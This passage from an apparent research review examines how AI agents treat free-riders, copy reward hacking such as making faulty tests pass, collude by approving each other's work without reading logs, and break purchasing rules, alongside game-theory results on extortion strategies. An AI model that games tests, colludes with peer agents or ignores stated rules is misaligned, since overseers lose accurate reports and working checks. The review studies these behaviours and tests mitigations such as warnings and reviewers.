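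Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, by contrast, contributed about 2.3 units a round until the group could no longer reach the target, then stopped because further contributions were useless. Its partners' free-riding therefore reduced its total contribution only by making the target impossible to reach. In a public goods game without a target, where every contribution benefits the group, the same model might never stop contributing.

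None of these three models matched its partners the way a typical conditional cooperator does. Luna paid its share beside partners who paid about the same, but paid less beside those who paid much more or much less. It paid even less beside the most generous partners than beside the free-riders, so an experiment that included only free-riders would have made it look like a conditional cooperator. The paper's title, *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, is slightly misleading because most models did adapt to their partners. The kind of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in payments for every model except Grok, while the level of risk, which should have mattered a lot, explained at most 5%, even counting its interaction with partner type.

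A two-player game measures the response to a free-rider more directly, because the free-rider is the only other player. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open models play 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against programs with fixed strategies. They compared how often each model cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation and after a round in which it was exploited, meaning that only its partner defected. Qwen3-8B cooperated 93 percentage points less often after being exploited. The drop was 47 points for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, 14 for Gemma 3 12B and 9 for Olmo 3 7B Think. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated 28 points more often after being exploited.

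Three of these models (Qwen, DeepSeek and Olmo) reason before answering, and Jung and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning are passively compliant, which leaves them open to exploitation. But Olmo responded less than Gemma, so reasoning alone doesn't predict which models respond. The payoffs also weaken the case for retaliating. Mutual cooperation gave each player 3 points, mutual defection gave each 1, and a lone defector got 5 while its victim got nothing. The harshest program cooperated 69% of the time after mutual cooperation and 54% of the time after exploiting its partner, but never after its partner had defected. Against this program, an agent that always cooperates earns about 1.9 points a round and the program earns about 3.7. Always defecting lowers the program's score to 1 point a round, but it also lowers the agent's own score to 1, a loss of nearly half.

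Many of the reasoning models' games against such programs ended close to mutual defection. Jung and colleagues found that Qwen's written reasoning included calculations of the expected payoff for a single round, which always favor defection. When they added a reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total, the gap between Qwen's cooperation with generous and with exploitative programs widened from 53 to 80 points, mainly because Qwen now kept cooperating with the generous ones. The reminder had little effect on Llama.

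The models also considered how strangers had treated others. In single-round games, the reasoning models' cooperation rate was 53 percentage points higher with partners who had a good record than with those who had a bad one. For the other models, the difference was 37 points. This is more encouraging than the reputation results in *CoopEval*, where one agent's caution could spoil another's reputation. However, that could not happen here because the experimenters had made up the records.

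### Agents that keep paying

Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 did not respond in any useful way in the game of Huynh and colleagues. Qwen3-235B paid the most when its partners never paid, at about 3 units a round both before and after the target was lost, compared with an average of 1.8 among copies of itself. Arithmetic mistakes may explain part of this, because the prompts listed every past payment but not the running total, but they can't explain why it paid more than usual from the start.

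Qwen3-235B also shows that a model can be exploited in one setting and exploit others in another. When its five partners always paid their exact share, its habit of not paying in the last round almost always left the group one payment short of its target. The model seems to react more to the round number than to its partners. The smaller Qwen3-8B, however, was the most responsive model that Jung and colleagues tested. Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering and Qwen3-235B did not, but they also played different games. A model's family is therefore a poor guide to how it treats free-riders.

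The timing of free-riding also matters. Qwen3-235B skipped the last round, and the Gemini agents paying beside it had seen no reason to stop before then. Their groups failed because an exact equal split leaves no margin for a missed payment. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok, which paid slightly or much more than necessary, usually succeeded with the same partner. If Qwen had skipped the first round instead, the others would have had nine rounds to cut back or make up the difference.

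Cooperative agents that keep contributing despite a free-rider prevent free-riding from spreading through their reactions, but they leave the free-rider with its full profit. An observer who tracked only contributions would miss this profit.

### Free-riders drawn upward

Cooperative agents can also influence free-riders. In Li and Shirado's mixed groups, o1 gave modestly more than it did among copies of itself. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, language-model agents manage a shared resource. In one scenario, a greedy newcomer joined a community that had been cooperating. The newcomer might learn restraint, or the older members might abandon it. Whether the resource survives doesn't show which happened, because a sufficiently greedy newcomer can exhaust it while everyone else holds back.

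Jung and colleagues measured how cooperators and score-maximising agents affected each other in societies of five copies of the same model. Every pair played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and the agents then played another set of matches with anonymous partners and a summary of earlier play. In the mixed societies, two agents were told to be steadfast cooperators. The other three had no assigned character and were told only to maximise their total score, so they were not necessarily free-riders to begin with. The table shows how each type's cooperation rate differed, in percentage points, from its rate in a society of only its own type.

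| Model | Ordinary agents | Steadfast cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +14.2 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | +11.8 | −19.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | +0.9 | −12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −11.5 | −5.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −8.9 | −23.5 |

Ordinary agents running on Qwen and DeepSeek became more cooperative in mixed groups. Those running on Olmo hardly changed, and those running on Llama and Gemma became less cooperative. Qwen and DeepSeek agents had also retaliated most strongly against exploitation. This fits conditional cooperation, in which agents cooperate more when their partners do and less when they don't. It is in tension with the paper's general conclusion that reasoning models undermine long-term cooperation, because Qwen and DeepSeek are two of the three reasoning models, and cooperative partners made their agents more cooperative in these societies.

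The improvement may have been limited to matches with the steadfast cooperators. An ordinary agent in a mixed society has four partners, two of them steadfast. If Qwen's agents cooperated 28 points more often with those two and no more often with the other two, their average would rise by the same 14 points. Only a comparison of matches between ordinary agents would show whether they also cooperated more with each other.

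Agents can also exploit generous partners, which may be what happened with Llama and Gemma. Among the newer models, Luna paid less beside Grok agents, holding back from the start. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also paid less as the number of Grok agents in their group rose, but mostly because they stopped once Grok's large payments had secured the target, after which further payments would have been wasted.

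The steadfast cooperators gave less in mixed societies with every model, partly because their instructions told them to answer a defection with a brief one of their own, such as defecting for a single round, and then try to restore cooperation. The three matchers in the earlier example lacked that last step. They could give less as the average fell, but none would ever give more than the group had given the round before.

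## Do agents copy rule-breaking that they see others profit from?

Agents can also pick up a self-interested strategy by copying one another. Reward hacking, which exploits a flaw in how work is graded, is a good case to study because the agent breaks the rules to raise its own score, often using a trick that other agents can learn.

Rule-breaking differs from free-riding in what happens when others copy it. In the four-player game, a free-rider earns less with each player that copies it. But a coding agent that cheats to pass a faulty test loses nothing when its teammates do the same, because the test will pass every agent that cheats. The cheating doesn't harm honest teammates either, so they have nothing to retaliate against. If they start cheating too, conditional cooperation can't easily explain why.

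### An accepted cheat in a shared record

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the largest test so far, with 17 experiments and 20,111 agents from six commercial models. An agent here is one model session that submitted work, counted again in each round. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing the design and analysis before running them.

The programming problems came from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a benchmark in which one visible test expects a wrong answer, so every correct program fails it. Vaid told agents not to change the tests or tailor code to them, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

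When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents that shared a record of the code each member had submitted in the previous round. An automatic label marked each submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it did not. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated. In later rounds, the cheating rate was 94% among agents that saw an accepted cheat and 4% among those that saw only honest work.

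These two figures probably overstate the effect of seeing a cheat. Some problems may tempt agents more than others, and on those problems an agent is more likely to see a cheat and also more likely to cheat regardless. In most of the other experiments, Vaid planted the record and so controlled what each agent saw. With no cheat in the record, 44% of Luna agents, 9% of GPT-4.1 agents and 17% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents cheated. With one accepted cheat in the record, the rates were 96%, 86% and 58%, and with three they were 100%, 94% and 68%. Seeing accepted cheats therefore made agents running these models much more likely to cheat.

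In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code rather than pasting in what it saw, so it was the idea of fitting a program to the test that spread.

### Permission and method

An agent that sees a teammate's cheat accepted could learn a method that works, or it could infer that the system permits cheating. To separate these effects, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed the labels and instructions around it. The table shows results for Luna from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

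| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| Only a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, with no label and no such sentence | 64% |
| The cheat labelled accepted, without the sentence | 81% |
| The cheat with the sentence, without a label | 88% |
| The cheat with both | 96% |
| The accepted cheat, plus a line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |

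The sentence about acceptance also explains why a third of the team agents cheated before anyone had set an example. The team instructions included that sentence, but agents working alone did not receive it.

Both permission and method matter. The sentence alone raised cheating from 6% to 44%, and a teammate's cheat alone raised it to 64%. Vaid had predicted that acceptance would drive copying, and reports that the odds of copying were 22 times as high with an accepted cheat as with one that was rejected, reversed or unlabelled. But odds make a gap of 32 percentage points look enormous near 100%, since a rate of 96% means odds of 24 to 1 and 64% means less than 2 to 1. In percentage points, the example raised cheating more than the label did. Most agents also copied a cheat that the record marked as rejected.

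An agent that sees a teammate's unlabelled cheat still learns both how to cheat and that a teammate does it. To see how much the teammate mattered, Vaid presented the same accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt. Of 84 agents, 72 still used it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on another agent's involvement.

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) found that models often abandon correct answers after reading a repeated wrong one, even when no source is named. Six small open models answered a question, read a wrong answer six times, and then answered again. They abandoned a correct answer in 66.5% of cases when nobody was named as the source, and in 57.4% when numbered persons each gave the wrong answer. Simply asking them to check again changed their answer in only 10.3% of cases. The models had no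 rule to break, but the result is a reason to be careful about calling copying "social", because a model that repeats what it has read may be reacting to the text and not to whoever wrote it.

Another of Vaid's changes is harder to classify. When the record included a written admission that the test was wrong, but still showed the method and its acceptance, GPT-4.1's rate of copying fell by 42 percentage points (to 44%) and Terra's by 29 (to 32%), but Luna's fell by only 14 (to 81%). Perhaps some agents had taken the acceptance as a sign that the odd expected answer was intended. If so, they copied partly because they misunderstood the task, not only because they were tempted.

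### When breaking the rule takes no skill

If knowing the method matters this much, seeing others break a rule should have less effect when the method is obvious. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested such a case. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant under a regulation that required suppliers to hold an environmental certificate for large purchases. The cheapest supplier with the certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without it charged $2,800.

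News that another company's agent had escaped an audit significantly lowered compliance in only two models, Nemotron 3 Super (by 41 percentage points) and Grok 4.1 Fast (by 28). Some of the others were already breaking the rule so often that their compliance could not fall much further. News that a peer had been fined had a stronger effect. When the stated fine was small, it raised compliance from 8% to 92% in Grok and from 12% to 80% in Gemini 3 Flash.

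A manager's permission had a stronger effect than the example of a peer who got lucky. When the prompt included a manager's blanket authorisation, compliance fell to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine level. An "accepted" label from the grading system may work more like the manager's authorisation than the peer's example, which would explain why it influenced Vaid's agents so strongly.

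### Pairs that approve each other's work

Rule-breaking can also become common in a group without anyone copying it. Shi, Zhang and Yang, in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work. According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, each pair completed a series of ten tasks, such as testing code or querying a database, and earned points for correctly judging each other's results. The rules allowed an agent to approve its partner's work only after reading the complete log. But messages were limited to 200 characters and the logs averaged 5,289, so an agent that followed the rules had to reject everything, although 85% to 94% of the work was correct.

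Both agents approved without the full log at some point in 94% of the series, across ten models, and in 66% of all rounds. Rzeczpospolita describes three routes to this outcome:

- Agents openly agreed to approve each other's work. Gemini 3.7 Flash did this in 90% of its trials.
- One agent took the risk and received the reward, and the other then lowered its own standard. This was typical of GPT-5.6 Luna, at 62.5%.
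- Both agents decided separately, without discussing it, that they could ignore the rule. This was most common with Claude Opus 4.6, at 68%.

Only the second route looks like copying. Open agreement is a joint decision, and when two agents reach the same conclusion independently, nothing has spread between them. The 94% therefore measures how often pairs broke the rule, not how readily rule-breaking spreads from one agent to another.

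Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested the copying explanation in the same environment with GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. After a pair of agents had twice approved each other's work against the rule, Cahyono wiped one agent's memory, in effect replacing it with a newcomer. When the reward also stopped, the experienced agent kept approving in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model, while the newcomer never approved with any of the three models.

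When the reward continued, the newcomers started to approve, in 40% of verdicts for GPT-6 Luna, 79% for DeepSeek and 49% for Gemini. But in pairs where both agents had lost their memory, the rates were 31%, 79% and 22%, so only the Gemini newcomers were clearly influenced by an experienced partner. Most of the newcomers' change came from their own rewards. As with the purchasing assistants, the newcomers needed no method, because approving takes no skill.

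*Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty* recounts earlier work in which people became more dishonest after they saw a group member openly cheat for personal gain. *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty* describes an experiment in which two people earned money if they reported the same die roll. The pairs reported more matches than expected by chance, and more than people who rolled and reported alone.

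### How long the habit lasts

Vaid tested whether agents that copy a cheat carry the habit over to a new problem. In the same conversation, agents received a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. This is the best evidence in these experiments that agents copy cheating as a habit, because the second record contained no cheat to imitate.

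The habit mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes; the rates were then 39% and 32%. Cahyono's results also suggest that the habit depends on memory, since wiping both agents' memory ended the improper approvals in every pair, while removing only part of it usually did not. The models' weights never changed in either study, so picking up a cheat does not permanently alter an agent, and a system that gives each task to a fresh agent without shared records would lose the habit.

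### Networks of 256 agents

To test whether a single cheat could spread further, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem over five rounds and could see six neighbors' previous code, which was unlabeled. In each network, Vaid made one agent always cheat and 64 always submit honest code, leaving the other 191 free to choose.

On the first of two problems, 11% of the free agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% cheated three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. Cheating was slightly more common in networks where an agent's neighbors were mostly not connected to each other (34%) than in clustered networks (26%), but there were too few networks to be confident in this difference.

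The planted cheater cannot account for most of the early cheating. Its six neighbors make up at most about 3% of the 191 free agents, so most of the first 11% to cheat must have seen only honest code. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none when the record was empty. This suggests that seeing honest attempts fail can start the cheating that others then copy.

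On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Judging from the counts, these agents belonged to four of the 12 networks. Each agent had only one problem, so this result doesn't test whether the habit carried over from one problem to another. Rule-breaking spread through networks on only one of the two problems tested, so this finding is much less certain than the effect of an accepted cheat in a small team.

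Vaid's study also has more general limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and the first 14 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna. The study is a preprint by a single author, who declares equity in a start-up that uses groups of agents to simulate companies.

### Which models copy

All the OpenAI models that Vaid tested and two small open models often copied cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

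An earlier Claude model behaved very differently in a study by researchers at Meta. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models in a setting where they learned to exploit a weak automatic test. They then took code that these "source" models had written for other tasks, showed it to other models, and counted how often those models cheated in their own work. The table gives the results in percent for a source model with 14 billion parameters. The last column gives the share of the tasks that the tested model failed at first in which it cheated after seeing the error.

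| Model | After 3 examples | After 10 examples | After a failed attempt, with 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 77 | 81 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66 | 77 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52 | 85 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 17 | 44 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 41 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 4 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column suggests why GPT-5.5's near-zero rate seems to conflict with Vaid's results for OpenAI models. GPT-5.5 cheated mainly after an honest attempt had failed, and an honest program could pass the tasks of Hu and colleagues, whereas every honest attempt fails in Vaid's tasks. Hu and colleagues also counted a submission as cheating only if the program did not solve the task, so their table would omit any unnecessary exploit that a strong programmer added to a correct solution.

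To copy an exploit, a model must be both able and willing to use it. Most of the open models copied at rates near zero, perhaps because they didn't recognise the exploit or couldn't reproduce it. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 must have had the ability. The form of the exploit also mattered. Opus 4.7 copied a second source model's cheat in only 19% of cases after ten examples. That cheat looked unrelated to solving the task, whereas the first model's resembled ordinary testing files.

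Copying doesn't seem to rise or fall steadily with reasoning ability. GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, copied an accepted cheat more often than the newer reasoning model Terra. Claude Opus 5 copied directly much less often than Opus 4.7, and Opus 5.5 did not cheat in Vaid's tests, which suggests that changes in training reduced copying. But the tasks differed, and Opus 5 still cheated often after a failed attempt.

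Reasoning ability is more clearly linked to starting to cheat than to copying others who cheat. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The training increased how often they exploited flaws by 32% to 170%, with the largest increases in coding. On the impossible tasks set by Zhong and colleagues, more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

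There is less evidence on how reasoning affects how easily others influence a model, and it comes from tasks without a rule to break. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that step-by-step reasoning makes models less likely to join a wrong majority but also less likely to accept a correct one. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), agents made an estimate in a financial audit, and a colleague then challenged it. The challenge moved the estimate in eleven settings, all except the one with OpenAI's Astra. To show whether reasoning itself makes copying more likely, a study would have to test the same model with reasoning turned on and off after it sees a teammate cheat.

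Hu and colleagues do show that a strategy can spread from weaker agents to stronger ones. Cheats from their source models, which had 12 and 14 billion parameters, reached some of the most capable commercial models. Influence ran the other way in Li and Shirado's groups, where the stronger reasoner made its partners less cooperative.

### When copying grows and when it dies out

Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat becomes more common as agents build on one another's code. Suppose that a small share x of the submissions that pass the test are cheats, and that each agent sees k of them. The chance that one of the k is a cheat is then about kx. If an agent that sees one cheat copies it with probability θ, and an agent that sees none passes honestly with probability u, the share of cheats among the next round's passing submissions is about

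x′ = R · x, where R = kθ/u

Cheating spreads if R is above 1 and fades if it is below. For an agent that sees five submissions and solves half of its tasks honestly, R exceeds 1 when θ is above 10%. If the agent solves 90% of them honestly, θ has to be above 18%. Cheating therefore spreads less easily among better programmers, even if each is equally willing to copy, because honest solutions make up more of the submissions they see. Vaid's problems are the extreme case, since no honest program can pass and every accepted submission is a cheat.

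The formula assumes that nobody cheats without an example, which was not true of Vaid's agents. But it fits the results when Hu and colleagues passed code along chains of agents after the source model had left. Over the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains and grew in some that used Gemini 3.1 Pro. As the chains went on, comments in the code also justified the cheat more often and more persuasively, so agents were passing on a justification along with the method.

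Cheating can also spread when agents that cheat are given more work. Hu and colleagues had coordinating agents assign each task to one of four AI programmers, based partly on which had passed the test before. Several coordinators chose the cheating model more often than an honest version of the same model, though the coordinators never cheated themselves.

### Warnings, reviewers and repairs

A warning from an honest agent can stop a cheat from spreading if it comes early enough. When the record showed an unlabelled cheat, 54 of Vaid's 84 agents copied it. After a teammate posted a message in the chat naming the faulty test and the rule, only 18 did. In another experiment, one warning reduced the number of cheats from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. In the large networks, cheating reached 12% after three rounds when the planted honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30%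 without them.

The same kind of warning prevented much less cheating once the system had accepted the cheat. In a direct comparison, 82% of warned agents cheated when the cheat was labelled accepted, and 20% when it had no label. The warning's placement also mattered. A warning in the record above an honest agent's code had almost no effect (78 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 81 without it), perhaps because agents were looking there for code that worked.

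Rejecting cheats is not enough to prevent more cheating if other agents can still read them. In Vaid, an AI reviewer assessed each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record cheated too. Vaid did not test whether removing rejected work from the record would help.

A reviewer can still keep cheats out of the finished product. In tests by Hu and colleagues, separate reviewing agents blocked most cheats, but they approved more when they could see that the code had passed the automatic test. Even the reviewers that caught almost all the cheats rejected some honest solutions.

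Cahyono reduced improper approvals most reliably by making the rule possible to follow. Agents that had been improperly approving each other's work learned that they could now send complete logs. When Cahyono then planted errors in the work they checked, they approved it in only 2 of 135 cases. A penalty of 10 points for each improper approval had barely changed their behavior, and an audit message naming the violation had a large effect on only one of the three models.

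## Do agents that exploit others also outlast them?

An agent can earn more than every partner it meets and still belong to a type that dies out. Selection depends on a type's average earnings across all its partners, and as a type spreads, more of those partners are of its own type. In Li and Shirado's mixed groups, o1 out-earned GPT-4o in the early rounds, but groups of four o1 agents earned far less than groups of four GPT-4o agents.

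### Extortion in a repeated game

The first claim has a striking proof. As Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed, one player can fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run average scores, whatever the other player does. They call such strategies zero-determinant strategies, after a determinant that becomes zero in the proof. In their standard example, mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. An extortioner with a factor of 3 enforces

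s_E − 1 = 3 · (s_P − 1)

where s_E is the extortioner's average score and s_P is the partner's. For every point the partner earns above the mutual-defection payoff of 1, the extortioner earns three.

To do this, the extortioner needs only four probabilities, one for each possible outcome of the last round.

| Last round | Extortioner's payoff | Partner's payoff | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | (own payoff − 1) − 3 · (partner's payoff − 1) |
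|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 | −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 | 5 | 1/2 | −13 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 | 7 |
| Neither cooperated | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column measures how far the round departed from the intended relation. The extortioner shifts its chance of cooperating by 1/26 of that number, starting from 1 if it has just cooperated and from 0 if it has just defected. The chance is therefore 1 − 4/26, or 11/13, after mutual cooperation and 7/26 after the extortioner exploits its partner. Over a long game these shifts must average zero, because the rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. The numbers in the last column then also average zero, so the intended relation holds on average.

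If the partner always defects, both players earn 1 point. If it always cooperates, it earns 1.91 and the extortioner earns 3.73, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. The partner therefore does best by always cooperating. Press and Dyson also simulated a partner that kept making small changes to raise its own score against an extortioner with a factor of 5. In every run, the partner ended up cooperating fully and earned 1.59 points while the extortioner earned 3.94, though Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens. This partner responds to exploitation by cooperating more, the opposite of GPT-4o's response.

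Finding an extortion strategy may take some reasoning, but playing it takes almost none. Press and Dyson prove that remembering more rounds doesn't help the extortioner's partner in games that repeat indefinitely. If the partner understands that the extortioner might change its strategy, it can refuse to cooperate until it gets better terms, though this lowers both players' scores in the meantime. Refusing works only if the extortioner notices and adjusts. If the extortioner is running a fixed program, the partner just loses points.

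People give in to extortion under some conditions. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory games between people and computer players. When the games were long and people knew that their partner was a computer, extortion earned more than a generous strategy. More than half of the extortionate players finished with a higher average than mutual cooperation would have given them. The computer never met another extortioner, so the experiment supports the claim that extortion can succeed against people but can't test how extortioners do against each other.

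### Why extortioners do not take over

When two extortioners meet, they eventually get stuck in mutual defection and earn only 1 each, because neither cooperates after both have defected. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) identified this as the reason extortion is unstable in a population. The table gives each strategy's long-run score against each partner. It includes one generous strategy, whose score falls below the mutual-cooperation score of 3 by twice as much as its partner's does (3 − s_G = 2 · (3 − s_P)).

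| Own strategy | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, factor 3 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.73 | 1 |
| Generous | 1.4 | 3 | 3 | 0.78 |
| Always cooperate | 1.91 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1.89 | 5 | 1 |

In a population of extortioners and players that always cooperate, the first few extortioners earn close to 3.73 and spread. As they become more common, they meet one another more often, and their advantage disappears when they reach 44% of the population. This extortioner therefore can't take over, even against the easiest possible victims. With extortioners at 44%, players earn about 2.5 on average, compared with 3 before the extortioners arrived.

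Generous players do better against extortioners, even though they lose every match to them, scoring 1.4 to the extortioner's 2.2. Generous players earn 3 each when they play each other, while extortioners earn only 1 each. If generous players make up a share x of a large population, they average 3x + 1.4(1 − x) and the extortioners average 2.2x + (1 − x), so the generous players are ahead whatever the value of x. But in a population of one generous player and one extortioner, the extortioner wins the only match. With these scores, generous players are sure to be ahead once there are five or more players in all.

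This fits a more general result from Stewart and Plotkin's *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013). In all but the smallest populations, generous zero-determinant strategies resisted replacement and could replace any non-cooperative zero-determinant strategy. Evolution still disproportionately favored generous strategies when populations could evolve any strategy for the repeated game.

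Adami and Hintze studied a different zero-determinant strategy, one that holds every partner to an average payoff of 2. It beat Pavlov, which repeats its last action after a good result and changes it after a bad one, by 2.455 to 2. But Pavlov earns 3 against itself and drove the zero-determinant strategy to extinction from every starting mix they tried. They then started 40 simulations with 1,024 copies of the zero-determinant strategy and allowed random mutations. The strategy evolved into a forgiving cooperator, which the original would have narrowly beaten without mutations.

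Extortioners can nevertheless help cooperation start. Among players that always defect, a newcomer that always cooperates earns 0 and disappears, and a lone generous player earns 0.78 while the defectors earn about 1. An extortioner earns the same as the defectors, so extortion can become common by chance. Cooperative newcomers then earn 1.91 or 1.4, while the extortioners around them earn 1, so cooperation can spread.

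Extortion is more durable when extortioners never meet each other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), find that its prospects improve significantly when the two players come from distinct populations, such as a host species and the organisms living inside it. Selling agents and buying agents would be a comparable case. An extortionate seller could earn 3.73 from a buyer that always cooperates, and would not earn less as other sellers copied it. Buyers could limit these earnings only by refusing to cooperate, and they would have to hold out longer than the sellers.

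An extortioner could also avoid doing badly against its own kind by recognising them and cooperating with them. It would earn 3 from its own kind instead of 1 and could replace unconditional cooperators completely, after which everyone would cooperate and it would have nobody left to exploit. Adami and Hintze calculated that their own zero-determinant strategy, with this ability added, would displace players that always defect once it made up more than 20% of the population. They expect the advantage to be short-lived, since others can evolve ways to counteract the recognition. AI agents may gain such an advantage more easily, because many are copies of the same few models.

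These calculations assume very long games between two players who can't leave, and they compare only a few strategies. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) analysed 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that performed well across diverse settings. An exploiter that wins against one set of partners may therefore do poorly against another.

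### When deeper reasoners displace shallower ones

Smarter players need not be extortioners, and theorists have separately studied whether deeper reasoning itself spreads. Mohlin (2009), in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, credits Stahl with a pioneering 1993 model. In it, the simplest players each follow a fixed action, while smarter players know how common each type is and work out which actions make sense given what the types below them will do. In a model like this, a simple player whose fixed action happens to be the best one earns as much as a player who deduces it. Selection then doesn't change their relative numbers, and if reasoning itself lowers a player's payoff, the simple player does better.

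Mohlin's model applies the replicator equation to levels of reasoning, starting from a level-0 player that picks at random. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, every level above 0 defects, so further reasoning earns nothing extra. In the traveler's dilemma, it can earn more. Prices in Mohlin's example run up to 200, but the equilibrium price and the bonus for undercutting are both 2. A level-1 seller names 196, and a level-2 seller undercuts it with 195.

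The result depends on whether the deeper reasoner can tell how deeply its partner reasons. For the case where it can, Mohlin assumes that two sellers at the same level recognise that they are and both play the equilibrium.

| Match | Earnings when levels are hidden | Earnings when deeper sellers can see their partner's level |
|---|---|---|
| Two level-1 sellers | 196 each | 2 each |
| Level 1 with level 2 | 193 and 197 | 193 and 197 |
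| Two level-2 sellers | 195 each | 2 each |

When levels are hidden, a level-2 seller always earns 1 or 2 points more than a level-1 seller would from the same partner. Level 2 therefore takes over, and each further step of reasoning spreads for the same reason. Mohlin proves that in games of this kind, only types that reason far enough to reach the equilibrium survive. The deepest reasoners outlast the others here, but they end up with 2 points each, far less than the shallow sellers they replaced.

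When deeper sellers can see their partner's level, both types survive. A level-2 seller that mostly meets other level-2 sellers earns little more than 2. A level-1 seller in the same population earns about 193, because its partners can rely on it to name a high price and undercut it only slightly. With just these two types, they earn the same when about 49% of sellers are at level 1.

But this coexistence depends on how equals treat one another. Mohlin's sellers recognise an equal and drive the price down to its minimum, whereas agents using Adami and Hintze's tagged strategy recognise one another and cooperate. Mohlin got similar results with two other assumptions about how equals interact, but the agents don't negotiate in either model. If strong AI agents recognised one another and agreed on high prices, they could displace the weaker agents without becoming poorer.

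In another of Mohlin's games, players that choose at random end up as 15/19 (79%) of the population. The action that does best against a random player earns nothing against itself, so players that take it limit their own spread, much as extortioners do. In the published version of the work, *Evolution of theories of mind*, Mohlin (2012) uses a level-k model and also concludes that lower types coexist with higher ones under plausible conditions.

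Mohlin leaves the cost of reasoning out of the formal analysis but points out that it would favor the lower types. How much it matters depends on what an extra step of reasoning earns. With hidden levels, level 2 gains at most 2 points a match, so a cost above 2 points would stop it from spreading. With visible levels, the gaps in earnings are so large that a cost of 10 points would raise level 1's share only from 49% to 52%. For AI agents, the cost includes the tokens they use, and users have less reason to prefer a shallow reasoner as tokens become cheaper.

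Deeper reasoning helps more when the game keeps changing. According to *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, agents that modelled other players' minds had a clear advantage in simulated tournaments with varying games, while fixed rules such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last action, did very badly. Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2014) argue that a player who knows others' preferences can adapt efficiently to unfamiliar games, unlike one who learns each game separately. A varied market could therefore favor strong reasoners for their adaptability rather than for exploiting others, and any selfish habits they had would spread with them.

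### Two selection experiments with opposite results

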